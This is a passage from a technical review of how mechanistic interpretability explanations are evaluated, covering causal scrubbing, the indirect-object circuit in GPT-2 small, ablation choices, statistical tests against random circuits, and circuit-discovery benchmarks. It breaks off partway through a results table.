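These percentages are not comparable with those for parentheses because the baseline is different. The team ran only the induction heads on unrelated text and left the rest of the model unchanged, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Recovering 35 percent of this small gap leaves a loss of about 0.194. If the baseline had been a much more damaged model with a loss of, say, 2.0, the same explanation would have scored 98 percent.

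The team then revised the explanation step by step. Allowing for the average effect of the other first-layer heads raised the score to 62 percent, and letting the induction heads match on the last three tokens instead of one raised it to 76 percent. Leaving four first-layer heads untouched in the queries and keys raised it to 91 percent, but did not explain what those heads were doing. A more specific version, in which three of the four act as if they attended only to the current token, scored 86 percent. Adding that the fourth head behaves unusually around quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops raised the score to 89 percent.

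The low first score led the team to a more accurate account, which informal checks might not have done. But the final 89 percent is weaker evidence than the same score on a first attempt would have been, because the team had used the score to decide what to change. It had also used the same pairings of texts throughout, which makes the versions easier to compare but means none of the later scores is an independent test. The team made only a few revisions, most of them suggested by how the heads behaved, so the room for overfitting was limited. Redwood also hoped to search for explanations automatically, and a search through thousands of candidates would leave much more room for it. Testing on fresh data would expose explanations that scored well by chance, but not those that exploit a flaw in the scoring method, because the same method would score the new data.

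### False explanations that score well

Chan and colleagues describe several such flaws, including one in which two errors cancel. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the model's score for the right token, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. An explanation that mentions only the induction head predicts a total of 10, which is correct, so the researcher has no reason to look for the rest.

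Splitting a component can also make a false explanation score better. If a model's output contains a noise term 2N, a researcher may rewrite it as N + N, which lets causal scrubbing draw the two halves from different inputs. The variance of the noise then falls from 4v to 2v, where v is the variance of N. This makes the scrubbed model look better than the real one, which can offset a mistake elsewhere in the explanation. Similarly, in the parentheses experiment, the team split what the third head receives at each position into four parts, and the score rose from 77 to 84 percent, although the explanation had become more specific. The team concluded that the gain was not legitimate, because mixing parts from different strings had diluted stray signals that a string was unbalanced.

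The most extreme case is a made-up game in which a model must guess the last bit of a scrambled number. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. A model that can't unscramble numbers should guess in easy rounds and answer "I don't know" for 0 points in hard ones, which averages 0.25 points per round. To test the false explanation that the model knows the answer in hard rounds, causal scrubbing replaces each hard input with one for which the explanation gives the same output. Half of these replacements are easy inputs on which the model happens to guess the original number's last bit. The scrubbed model therefore averages 5 points per hard round and about 2.6 per round overall. A score this far above the real model's would alert a careful researcher, but a smaller surplus could offset an error unnoticed.

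Vague explanations can earn high scores more easily than specific ones. The claim that the whole parenthesis network computes whether the string is balanced, with no account of its parts, permits no harmful swaps and so scores 100 percent. Chan and colleagues had no settled way to reward specificity, so readers must judge how much an explanation claims. The method also cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data. The first parenthesis explanation's score of 88 percent did not reveal that the check on the opening character was missing, because most strings that pass one version of the test also pass the other.

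Averages also hide failures. The explanation that scored 77 percent had a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings, which corresponds to a typical probability of under 3 percent for the right answer. It scored well overall because balanced strings were the minority. A failure on one input in a thousand would barely change the average, even if that input was the reason for studying the model. *interpretability science*, a critique of the method, also points out that effects can cancel in the average, and argues that no one can interpret a single number without a reference and a distribution.

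To remedy this, the team proposed letting an adversary add detail to an explanation. If a true addition changes the score a lot, the original explanation left out something important. In the first example, adding the inhibitory head would lower the predicted total from 10 to 7 and reveal the omission. The proposal was incomplete because two researchers can redraw the same network as different graphs, and nobody knows how to combine them.

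Explanations take work to write because each one needs a precise graph. The researcher must decide, for example, whether two components that the explanation treats as irrelevant should receive the same random input. Some claims are hard to test because the method requires exact agreement between inputs, and a data set may contain no second text with the same names in the same places. Computing time can also grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, since the algorithm follows each path through the graph separately.

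### Causal abstraction

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a detailed one. Their central experiment, the interchange intervention, sets some variables to the values they would have on a different input. They use the theory to describe causal scrubbing, activation patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders in a common language.

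The two approaches differ in which swaps they try. In the example with three numbers, a researcher could run an input whose first two numbers are both small, but replace A's activation with the one from an input whose first number is large. The explanation predicts that the output will change from no to yes, and an interchange intervention tests whether it does. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because the two inputs are not equivalent for A. It checks only that permitted swaps preserve performance, so it doesn't test changes in output that the explanation predicts.

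A commenter on Redwood's post at first described causal scrubbing's swaps as a subset of those in causal abstraction, but withdrew this because causal scrubbing can also send different inputs along different paths through the same component. The commenter thought the two methods might still accept mostly the same explanations, but was unsure how often their results would differ. Both methods still require researchers to come up with a good hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss real causal structure.

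### What Redwood concluded

A few months after publication, one of the authors commented that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret the scores, adding, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95 percent would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but a lower score could mean that it was good enough for practical use or nearly worthless. The author proposed using the score to find explanations and then judging them on a separate task, such as helping someone construct inputs that fool the model.

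In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available, but thought the project's main contribution had been negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and suggested that researchers who use a model's internals should measure performance on practical tasks instead. This is a strong conclusion to draw from low scores on a demanding test. Another commenter worried that causal scrubbing was too strict a test of what counts as a circuit, and the revised account of induction added to the simple one but kept its core.

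Causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method, did not become standard. Shlegeris gave three reasons: it is moderately annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers in the field pay little attention to whether their explanations are faithful. A reply to his review listed some uses, all on toy or very small models. In one of them, the explanation of modular addition held up well. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) still found that most interpretability studies used ad-hoc evaluations. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* instead uses formal statistical tests that a proposed circuit can pass or fail.

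### Causal scrubbing and the six complaints

Causal scrubbing helped most with untested interpretations. It turned explanations into testable predictions, and the standard account of induction failed when researchers tested all its parts together. However, false or vague explanations can still pass the test.

Causal scrubbing partly addressed the complaint that researchers select their measures, since any researcher can apply the same procedure to any explanation. But the team used different baselines for its two applications, and a researcher could choose whichever baseline gave the higher percentage. The method also partly addressed the complaint about selected examples, because the score covers a random sample of inputs instead of a few striking ones, though researchers still decide which explanations to publish.

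The score doesn't account for how many explanations researchers tried before finding one that scored well. The method also didn't change how researchers choose tasks. Chan and colleagues say they preferred tasks that a simple algorithm can solve, and they left out the trickier strings of parentheses partly because the network's behaviour on them was harder to explain. They also didn't compare the explanations with simpler tools, so the scores rank explanations of a network against one another but don't show whether any of them is more useful than a simpler tool.

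## The indirect object identification circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In November 2022, a month before *Causal Scrubbing*, another team at Redwood Research published a less demanding way to evaluate a circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes a certain kind of sentence. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, or the person who receives the drink. They attributed most of this behavior to 26 heads and tested that claim against three criteria: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, recommended the study as an illustration of how to reverse engineer real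 models rigorously, and counted the circuit as perhaps the third to be well understood in such a model.

### The task and the proposed circuit

The team generated sentences from 15 templates filled with common first names, places and objects. Each sentence mentions two people and then repeats one of them as the giver. The team measured performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the correct name typically about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3 percent of the sentences.

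Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. They sorted the heads into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, on the word after the giver's first mention, which name came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Look back from the giver's second mention to the first and record its position |
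| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

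To find these heads, the team worked backwards from the output with a technique it called path patching. The team replaced one head's activation with that head's activation on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the output. A sharp fall in the logit difference showed that the head had been sending useful information along that route. After finding the heads that affect the output directly, the team looked for the heads that affect those.

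Separate experiments supported the labels. When the team simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. The S-inhibition heads seemed to pass on which name repeats and where it first appeared. When the team replaced their outputs with ones in which both pieces of information pointed to the wrong person, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, meaning the model favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

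The team expected the model to fail when it ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads, called backup heads, compensated. The team kept the eight backup heads with the largest effects, using a cut-off it described as arbitrary. The size of the circuit therefore depends partly on judgement, and the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the NeurIPS conference website gives the number of heads as 28 instead of 26.

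### The three criteria

Let M be the whole model and C a circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when the model runs with every head outside C ablated. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing each ablated head's activation with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, because every original sentence repeats one.

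A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. It is complete if the two also stay close after the researcher removes the same heads from both. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K means C without the heads in K. When K is empty this is just the test of faithfulness, so a complete circuit must be faithful, but a faithful circuit may be incomplete.

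A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary heads. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some subset K of the other heads for which

|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K∪{v}))|

is large. In words, removing v must make a difference, at least once certain other heads have gone.

An invented example shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose a model has a name mover head N and a backup head B that does nothing until N stops working. One researcher proposes the circuit {N}, and another proposes {N, B}. The table gives the logit differences.

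| Heads removed | Model | Circuit {N} | Gap | Circuit {N, B} | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| N | 3.5 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 4.0 | – | – | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| N and B | 0.3 | – | – | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both circuits are equally faithful. But removing N breaks the first circuit and not the model, so the first circuit is incomplete. Anyone who relied on it would wrongly expect the model to fail when N fails.

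The example also shows why the definition of minimality includes the subset K. Removing B from the second circuit while N is present leaves the logit difference at 3.8, so testing B's removal alone would suggest that B is unnecessary. But removing B after N lowers the logit difference from 3.3 to 0.1, whereas removing a truly idle head would make no difference regardless of which other heads were missing.

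### How the circuit scored

The 26-head circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference, coming within 0.46 of the full 3.56. Some of this recovery depended on the MLPs, all of which the team left intact. When the team ablated every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference dropped to −1.1. The appendix on minimality, however, gives the circuit a logit difference of 2.62 with nothing removed, which is only 74 percent of the model's, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

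The team also tested a simpler circuit with 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. Its gap was only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it was the better circuit. This is probably because leaving out the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference, made up for the loss of heads that raise it.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all for completeness. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and then each group of heads, and found only small gaps. The simpler circuit did much worse on these tests, which is the main evidence that the extra heads belong. But they also ran a greedy search that built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The gaps reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's logit difference, and the two circuits did about equally badly. One of the subsets contained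 two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The team could not say what such mixtures revealed about the missing parts, and reported that the circuit failed their hardest tests.

Every head met the minimality criterion: for some choice of K, the set of heads already removed, removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of the full model's. Two of the backup heads barely met it. With all the name movers and negative name movers gone, removing either one lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. One name mover counted as necessary even though removing it after the other two improved the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, because the formula uses the absolute value of the change.

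Completeness is much harder to satisfy than minimality because a single bad subset refutes it, while minimality needs only one favourable subset for each head, which the researcher is free to search for. The team also had no figure for how much an irrelevant head would change the score, so it is hard to judge whether a 1 percent change is large.

### Casper's counterexample

Casper accepted that GPT-2 small is not a toy model, but he called the task cherry-picked. He gave an example in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to somebody. Bob and Charlie both appear twice, so the proposed algorithm discards them and outputs "Alice". Casper reported that GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie". The model evidently has ways of finding an indirect object that the circuit doesn't describe, so the study explains a narrower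 ability than the name "indirect object identification" suggests.

An experiment in the original study supports him. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model relies on repetition, repeating the correct name as well should make it err more often. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, it did so only 0.4 percent of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors. The results confirmed their prediction on new inputs. But when both names are repeated, the algorithm discards both and has no answer, while the model still preferred the right name 77 percent of the time.

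The paper, which came out before Casper's criticism, gives two reasons for choosing the task: it is linguistically meaningful, and an interpretable algorithm can solve it. The second reason largely concedes his point, because it means the task was chosen partly for being easy to explain. The paper also defends narrow, detailed studies by comparing them with the model organisms that biologists use to make discoveries that apply to other species. The backup heads fit this defence well, since Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, list backup behaviour among the well-known difficulties in finding circuits of any kind. But one task chosen for its simplicity gives no basis for estimating how many of a model's abilities have a compact circuit.

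The circuit may not work equally well across its own task. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. They also cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families.

### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

Miller and colleagues studied how much a faithfulness score depends on how researchers measure it. They identified six choices that anyone running an ablation has to make.

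| Choice | Options | Choice behind the 87 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Heads and MLPs, single neurons, sparse features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, noise, or the value from another prompt | Average |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those where the circuit claims no role for the component | The second |
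| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it to an altered one | Remove |
| Part to change | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Researchers compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six methodological choices. They then varied the method while keeping the indirect object identification circuit fixed.

Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Miller and colleagues thought that ablating edges at specific token positions best represented the original claim, because the original team had specified the circuit by its edges and positions. The median score with this method was well over 100 percent. A score above 100 means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does, so it is no better than a score of 100. Resampling activations instead of averaging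 them lowered the score, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Ablating components at every token position also lowered it.

Scores were also higher when the giver's name came first in the sentence than when it came second, and they rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. The original study had used about seven sentences per template.

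The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0, the averages are 2.25 and 2.0, so the circuit recovers 89 percent. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 138 percent. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

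As in causal scrubbing, a good average can hide a poor match on individual prompts. In the real data, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit that captures the model's method should match the model on nearly every prompt, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

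Two other published circuits were also sensitive to the choice of replacement values. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model. With edge ablation, it did much better when the replacement values were averages than when they came from other prompts. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With values from an athlete in a different sport, it scored 0 percent, worse than the 33 percent expected from guessing, because those values pointed to a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues did not fault the researchers who had found the sports circuit, because those researchers had only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

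*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports scores far from a perfect match of 1, ranging from 0.07 to 3.48 for circuits that process ambiguous sentences. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models. Their circuits looked up to 85 percentage points more accurate when the test kept every outgoing connection of the circuit's components than when it kept only the selected edges. For the indirect-object circuit, restricting the test to edges had instead raised the score, so readers cannot use a standard correction to compare a node-based score with an edge-based one.

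Miller and colleagues used very small transformers to show why no single ablation method is likely to be the right one. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know exactly how the model works. One such program computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. A connection in the compiled model carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input (resampling) changes nothing, but replacing it with zero (zero ablation) destroys the position information and breaks the model. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

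The same issue affected a published comparison of three circuit-finding algorithms. The algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation of it, but the researchers had graded them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and none fully recovered it. After Miller and colleagues switched to the circuit that resample ablation requires and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

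They concluded that the ablation method partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, the indirect object circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that behavior in place, so the circuit only has to include what makes the model pick the right name. Both are reasonable tests, so a score that changes with the method doesn't by itself show that a circuit is wrong. But a researcher who can choose among dozens of combinations, and needs to report only one, can usually find one that gives a good score.

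### Tests against random circuits

A gap of 0.46 is also hard to interpret without knowing what gap an arbitrary set of components would have. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Claudia Shi, Nicolas Beltran-Velez and colleagues addressed this by applying formal statistical tests to six published circuits. Two came from models that Tracr compiled. The other four, from trained models, were the circuits for indirect objects, induction and Python documentation, and a "greater-than" circuit. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

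They began with three strict tests, in which s is the score on a single prompt. The first, equivalence, checks whether the circuit C and the model M are equally likely to outperform each other. The hypothesis is

|P(s(C) > s(M)) − ½| < 0.1

so the circuit should do better than the model on roughly 40 to 60 percent of prompts.

The second test, independence, is run on what remains of the model after the circuit is ablated. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the remainder's scores should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's.

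The third, minimality, measures how much the score changes on average when one edge is removed from the circuit. To estimate the effect of an unnecessary edge, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges. Each edge of the original circuit should have a larger effect than 90 percent of these random ones, and the circuit fails if there is statistically significant evidence that any edge falls short. Because the test runs once for every edge, they divided the 5 percent significance level by the number of edges.

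| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the main results list the documentation circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differed significantly from random ones.

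The indirect-object circuit outperformed the model on 24 percent of prompts, compared with 3 to 10 percent for the other three circuits from trained models. On minimality, Claudia Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the indirect-object circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier finding that every head mattered, because a necessary head can have unnecessary connections.

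Both passes and failures on these tests need some caution. The tests are so strict that a useful approximation will often fail them. Claudia Shi and colleagues also ablated the indirect-object circuit differently from the original study, using values from other prompts instead of averages, and they acknowledge that conclusions can change with the set-up. A circuit passes the first two tests if the data show no problem, so low statistical power makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real failure.

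Two less strict tests compare each circuit with 100 random circuits, built from random paths between the model's input and output. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. The other two circuits outperformed random circuits containing 30 percent.

A random circuit with 90 percent of the edges is a weaker baseline than its size suggests. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90 percent, it has all 50 only about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Beating this baseline is still good evidence that the published circuits contain edges the model needs, most of which a random selection the size of a published circuit would miss.

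The other lenient test compares the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating a random one. Ablating each of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits made of the edges outside it. But on the indirect object and greater-than tasks, ablating the published circuit also did more damage than ablating the entire model. This result disappeared with zero ablation. Claudia Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, especially when the replacement values come from other prompts.

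### Random circuits and uncorrected search

These tests address the complaint about uncorrected search. The random circuits show what chance produces, and the stricter threshold for edges corrects for the number of edges tested. Researchers had needed both since experiments showed that untrained networks contain subnetworks that perform well.

The correction is incomplete because each random circuit is a single draw, while a published circuit is the result of a search. If a researcher generates 20 random circuits and keeps the most faithful, that circuit has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of belonging to the top tenth of random circuits, so it could easily look unusually faithful next to fresh random ones. A fairer comparison would run the same search on a randomised model, or use the best of an equal number of random circuits. This matters more for algorithms that test thousands of edges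 and keep those that improve the score than for the circuits here, since the best of 20 small random circuits would be unlikely to outperform circuits many times its size.

A search can also find many good circuits. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task by repeating the search with common and rare words. The circuits differed in their edges, but edges found with one kind of word generally worked for the others. In every model but the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. So a circuit can be faithful and far better than chance without being the only correct one, and its less important edges may depend on which run of the search produced it.

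### What the criteria answered

Of the six complaints, the criteria did the most to address untested readings, but they test only which heads belong in the circuit. Swapping the labels "name mover" and "induction head" would not change a circuit's scores. The evidence for the labels comes from the separate experiments, and Wang and colleagues listed several checks they had not had time to run, such as whether the duplicate token heads work by comparing tokens. Causal scrubbing is stricter here because it tests claims about what each component computes.

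The scores partly answer the complaint about cherry-picking, because they cover randomly generated sentences and the team published its worst completeness results along with its best. But researchers still choose which circuits to publish, and results vary widely between prompts, which an average can hide.

The complaint about selected measures now also applies to how researchers calculate them. Researchers often report faithfulness, so their papers seem to use the same measure, but different ablation methods can make the scores incomparable. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their method precisely. This lets readers see the choices, but researchers can still make them after seeing the results.

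The three criteria did not address the cherry-picking of tasks, and the success of the original study may have made it worse. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to indirect objects in GPT-2 small because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier findings are available for comparison. These are sensible reasons for one study, but together they keep researchers working on the same few sentence patterns.

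The study also included little outside comparison. The 13-head circuit was a useful baseline, but it came from the same analysis. The study's one practical application was finding misleading sentences with two repeated names, and Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these without the circuit.

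## Shared benchmarks for circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit largely by hand and scored it afterwards. From 2023, researchers automated the search, using the score to decide what to keep in a circuit as well as to grade the result. If the score is misleading, the algorithm will delete the wrong parts and return a bad circuit, and a researcher who grades that circuit with the same score won't notice. So besides comparing discovery methods, researchers need to know whether the score ranks better circuits above worse ones.

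### How the algorithms search

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) starts with every edge in the model and tests them in turn. It replaces the activation on an edge with the value from an altered prompt. If this changes the output by less than a chosen tolerance, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. The method is slow because it needs a run of the model for every candidate edge.

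Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

(x_u − x_u′) · ∂L/∂x_v

where x_u and x_u′ are u's outputs on the normal and altered prompts, and L is a measure of performance on the task. The gradient ∂L/∂x_v is the rate at which L changes with v's input. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the estimate for every edge, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest ones. This version is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

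The estimate can be badly wrong where the effect levels off. Suppose L rises one-for-one with v's input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat, and the input is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one. Replacing 3 with 0 lowers L by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates an effect of 0. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points, three fall on the rising part, so the average slope is 0.3. Multiplying it by the input difference of 3 gives an estimate of 0.9.

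*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library with thirteen circuit discovery algorithms and six diagnostics. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues built it partly because each research group's code fixes its own ablation method, and changing only the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

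### InterpBench: models with a known circuit

Researchers can grade a circuit discovery method against the right answer by testing it on a model built around a known circuit. Tracr's compiled transformers allow this, but most of their weights are zero, so a method that works on them might not work on a trained network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 more realistic, trained models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

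They assigned each component of the known circuit to a part of a new transformer, then trained the transformer on three requirements:

- It must give the right answers in ordinary runs.
- When an activation inside the circuit takes its value from another input, the output must change just as it does in the original program.
- When an activation outside the circuit takes its value from another input, the output must not change.

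Earlier work had used only the first two requirements, which a network can meet even when components outside the supposed circuit affect its answers. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three components, but the other two output x and −x, which cancel when the network adds all three outputs. The answers would be right, and replacing the first component's value would have the expected effect. But replacing the second component's value alone would also change the answer, so the supposed circuit would not be the whole mechanism. Gupta and colleagues found such effects in models they trained without the third requirement, and very little of this in models they trained with it.

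Zero ablation of components outside the circuits still affected the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The effect probably occurs because training penalises components outside the circuit only if their contribution varies between inputs. These components can therefore supply constants that the model needs, which zero ablation removes.

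Gupta and colleagues compared how well five discovery techniques ranked true edges above false ones on 16 of the models. ACDC clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing, which trains a mask that switches components on or off (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which treated circuits found by hand as correct, had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly. Gupta and colleagues took this to mean that they are equally good, but a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed with only 16 models.

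Plain EAP did poorly, possibly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. They kept training until the models met the second and third requirements perfectly on validation data, which may have left the gradients very small, and EAP depends on gradients. They present InterpBench as a test that any good method should pass, on the grounds that a method that fails on these small models won't give faithful results on large ones. But a method that failed only because of unusually small gradients might do better on an ordinary model.

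The models are also tiny. The indirect-object model, for example, has six layers with four heads each. Because each model performs a single task, InterpBench shows whether a method can recover a circuit when the network's components aren't also used for other tasks, as they are in a language model.

### MIB: faithfulness at many sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a broader benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), with four tasks, five models and two tracks. In the circuit track, researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component, from which the benchmark can build circuits of any size. This avoids judging a method by a single circuit whose size its authors chose.

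The benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size and summarises the curve in two ways, because researchers had used "circuit" to mean two different things. The area under the curve, where higher is better, suits those who meant the part of the model that performs the task well. Others meant the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, so the benchmark also measures the area between the curve and 1, where zero is best.

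The two can disagree, as in this invented example, where simple averages stand in for the areas.

| Share of edges kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average score | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Method B | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.075 | 0.175 |

Method B's circuits perform better because they leave out components that lower the right answer's score, such as the negative name movers, but Method A's circuits resemble the model more closely. With a single faithfulness score, a researcher could take faithfulness to mean either performance or resemblance, whichever suited the result.

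Attribution methods and methods that train a mask did best in the circuit track. A version of EAP-IG had the highest average, as Makou and colleagues note in their review of discovery methods.

The other track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a given concept. Researchers submit a location in the model and a way of splitting the activations there into features. The benchmark then changes the feature that supposedly carries the concept and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. In the Colosseum example, giving the landmark feature its value from the Louvre prompt should change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

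Distributed alignment search did best on this benchmark. This supervised method had an obvious advantage, since researchers train it to find the directions that carry the chosen concept, while an SAE learns its dictionary without labels for that concept. But SAE latents also did no better than neurons, the individual entries of the activation vector, even though neurons aren't supervised either and an SAE takes a large additional training run. The result covers only the concepts in the benchmark, so an SAE could still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

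*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on an open competition that used the same benchmark. Successful entries in the circuit track combined several methods or dropped components whose contribution was unstable. In the concept track, non-linear ways of splitting the activations improved scores substantially. This second result is harder to interpret because a more flexible transformation can do some of the computation itself, which makes a high score weaker evidence about how the model stores the concept.

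Mueller and colleagues concluded that the field had made real progress. Newer methods do tend to score higher on the shared benchmark, but in the circuit track, that counts as progress only if circuits with higher faithfulness are actually better.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (preprint, October 2026). They compared pairs of circuits of exactly the same size, so that neither could do better just by containing more of the model. They used four tasks on trained language models (indirect objects, greater-than, Python documentation and acronyms) and ten tasks from InterpBench.

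Each circuit received two scores. Faithfulness measured how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. Held-out agreement measured how often its answers matched the model's on 100 other prompts. On the greater-than task, an answer instead counted as correct if it was a later year, whatever the model had answered. Geng and colleagues called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with lower agreement had higher faithfulness.

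They first made circuits without a discovery algorithm, by replacing anywhere from one component to 75 percent of the components in a known circuit with others. Faithfulness computed with resampling misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of circuit pairs on the four language-model tasks and 0.7 to 16.3 percent on the InterpBench tasks. On the greater-than task, the rate rose from 4.4 percent with resampling to 53.4 percent with zero ablation. In the pairs misranked with zero ablation, the circuit ranked higher by faithfulness had, on average, 25.5 percentage points lower agreement than the other.

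They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task, which gave 1,680 circuits. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two circuits from the same method on the four language-model tasks. The numbers in brackets are the average loss of agreement in the misranked pairs, in percentage points. Edge-SP is a version of Subnetwork Probing that selects edges.

| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
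|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
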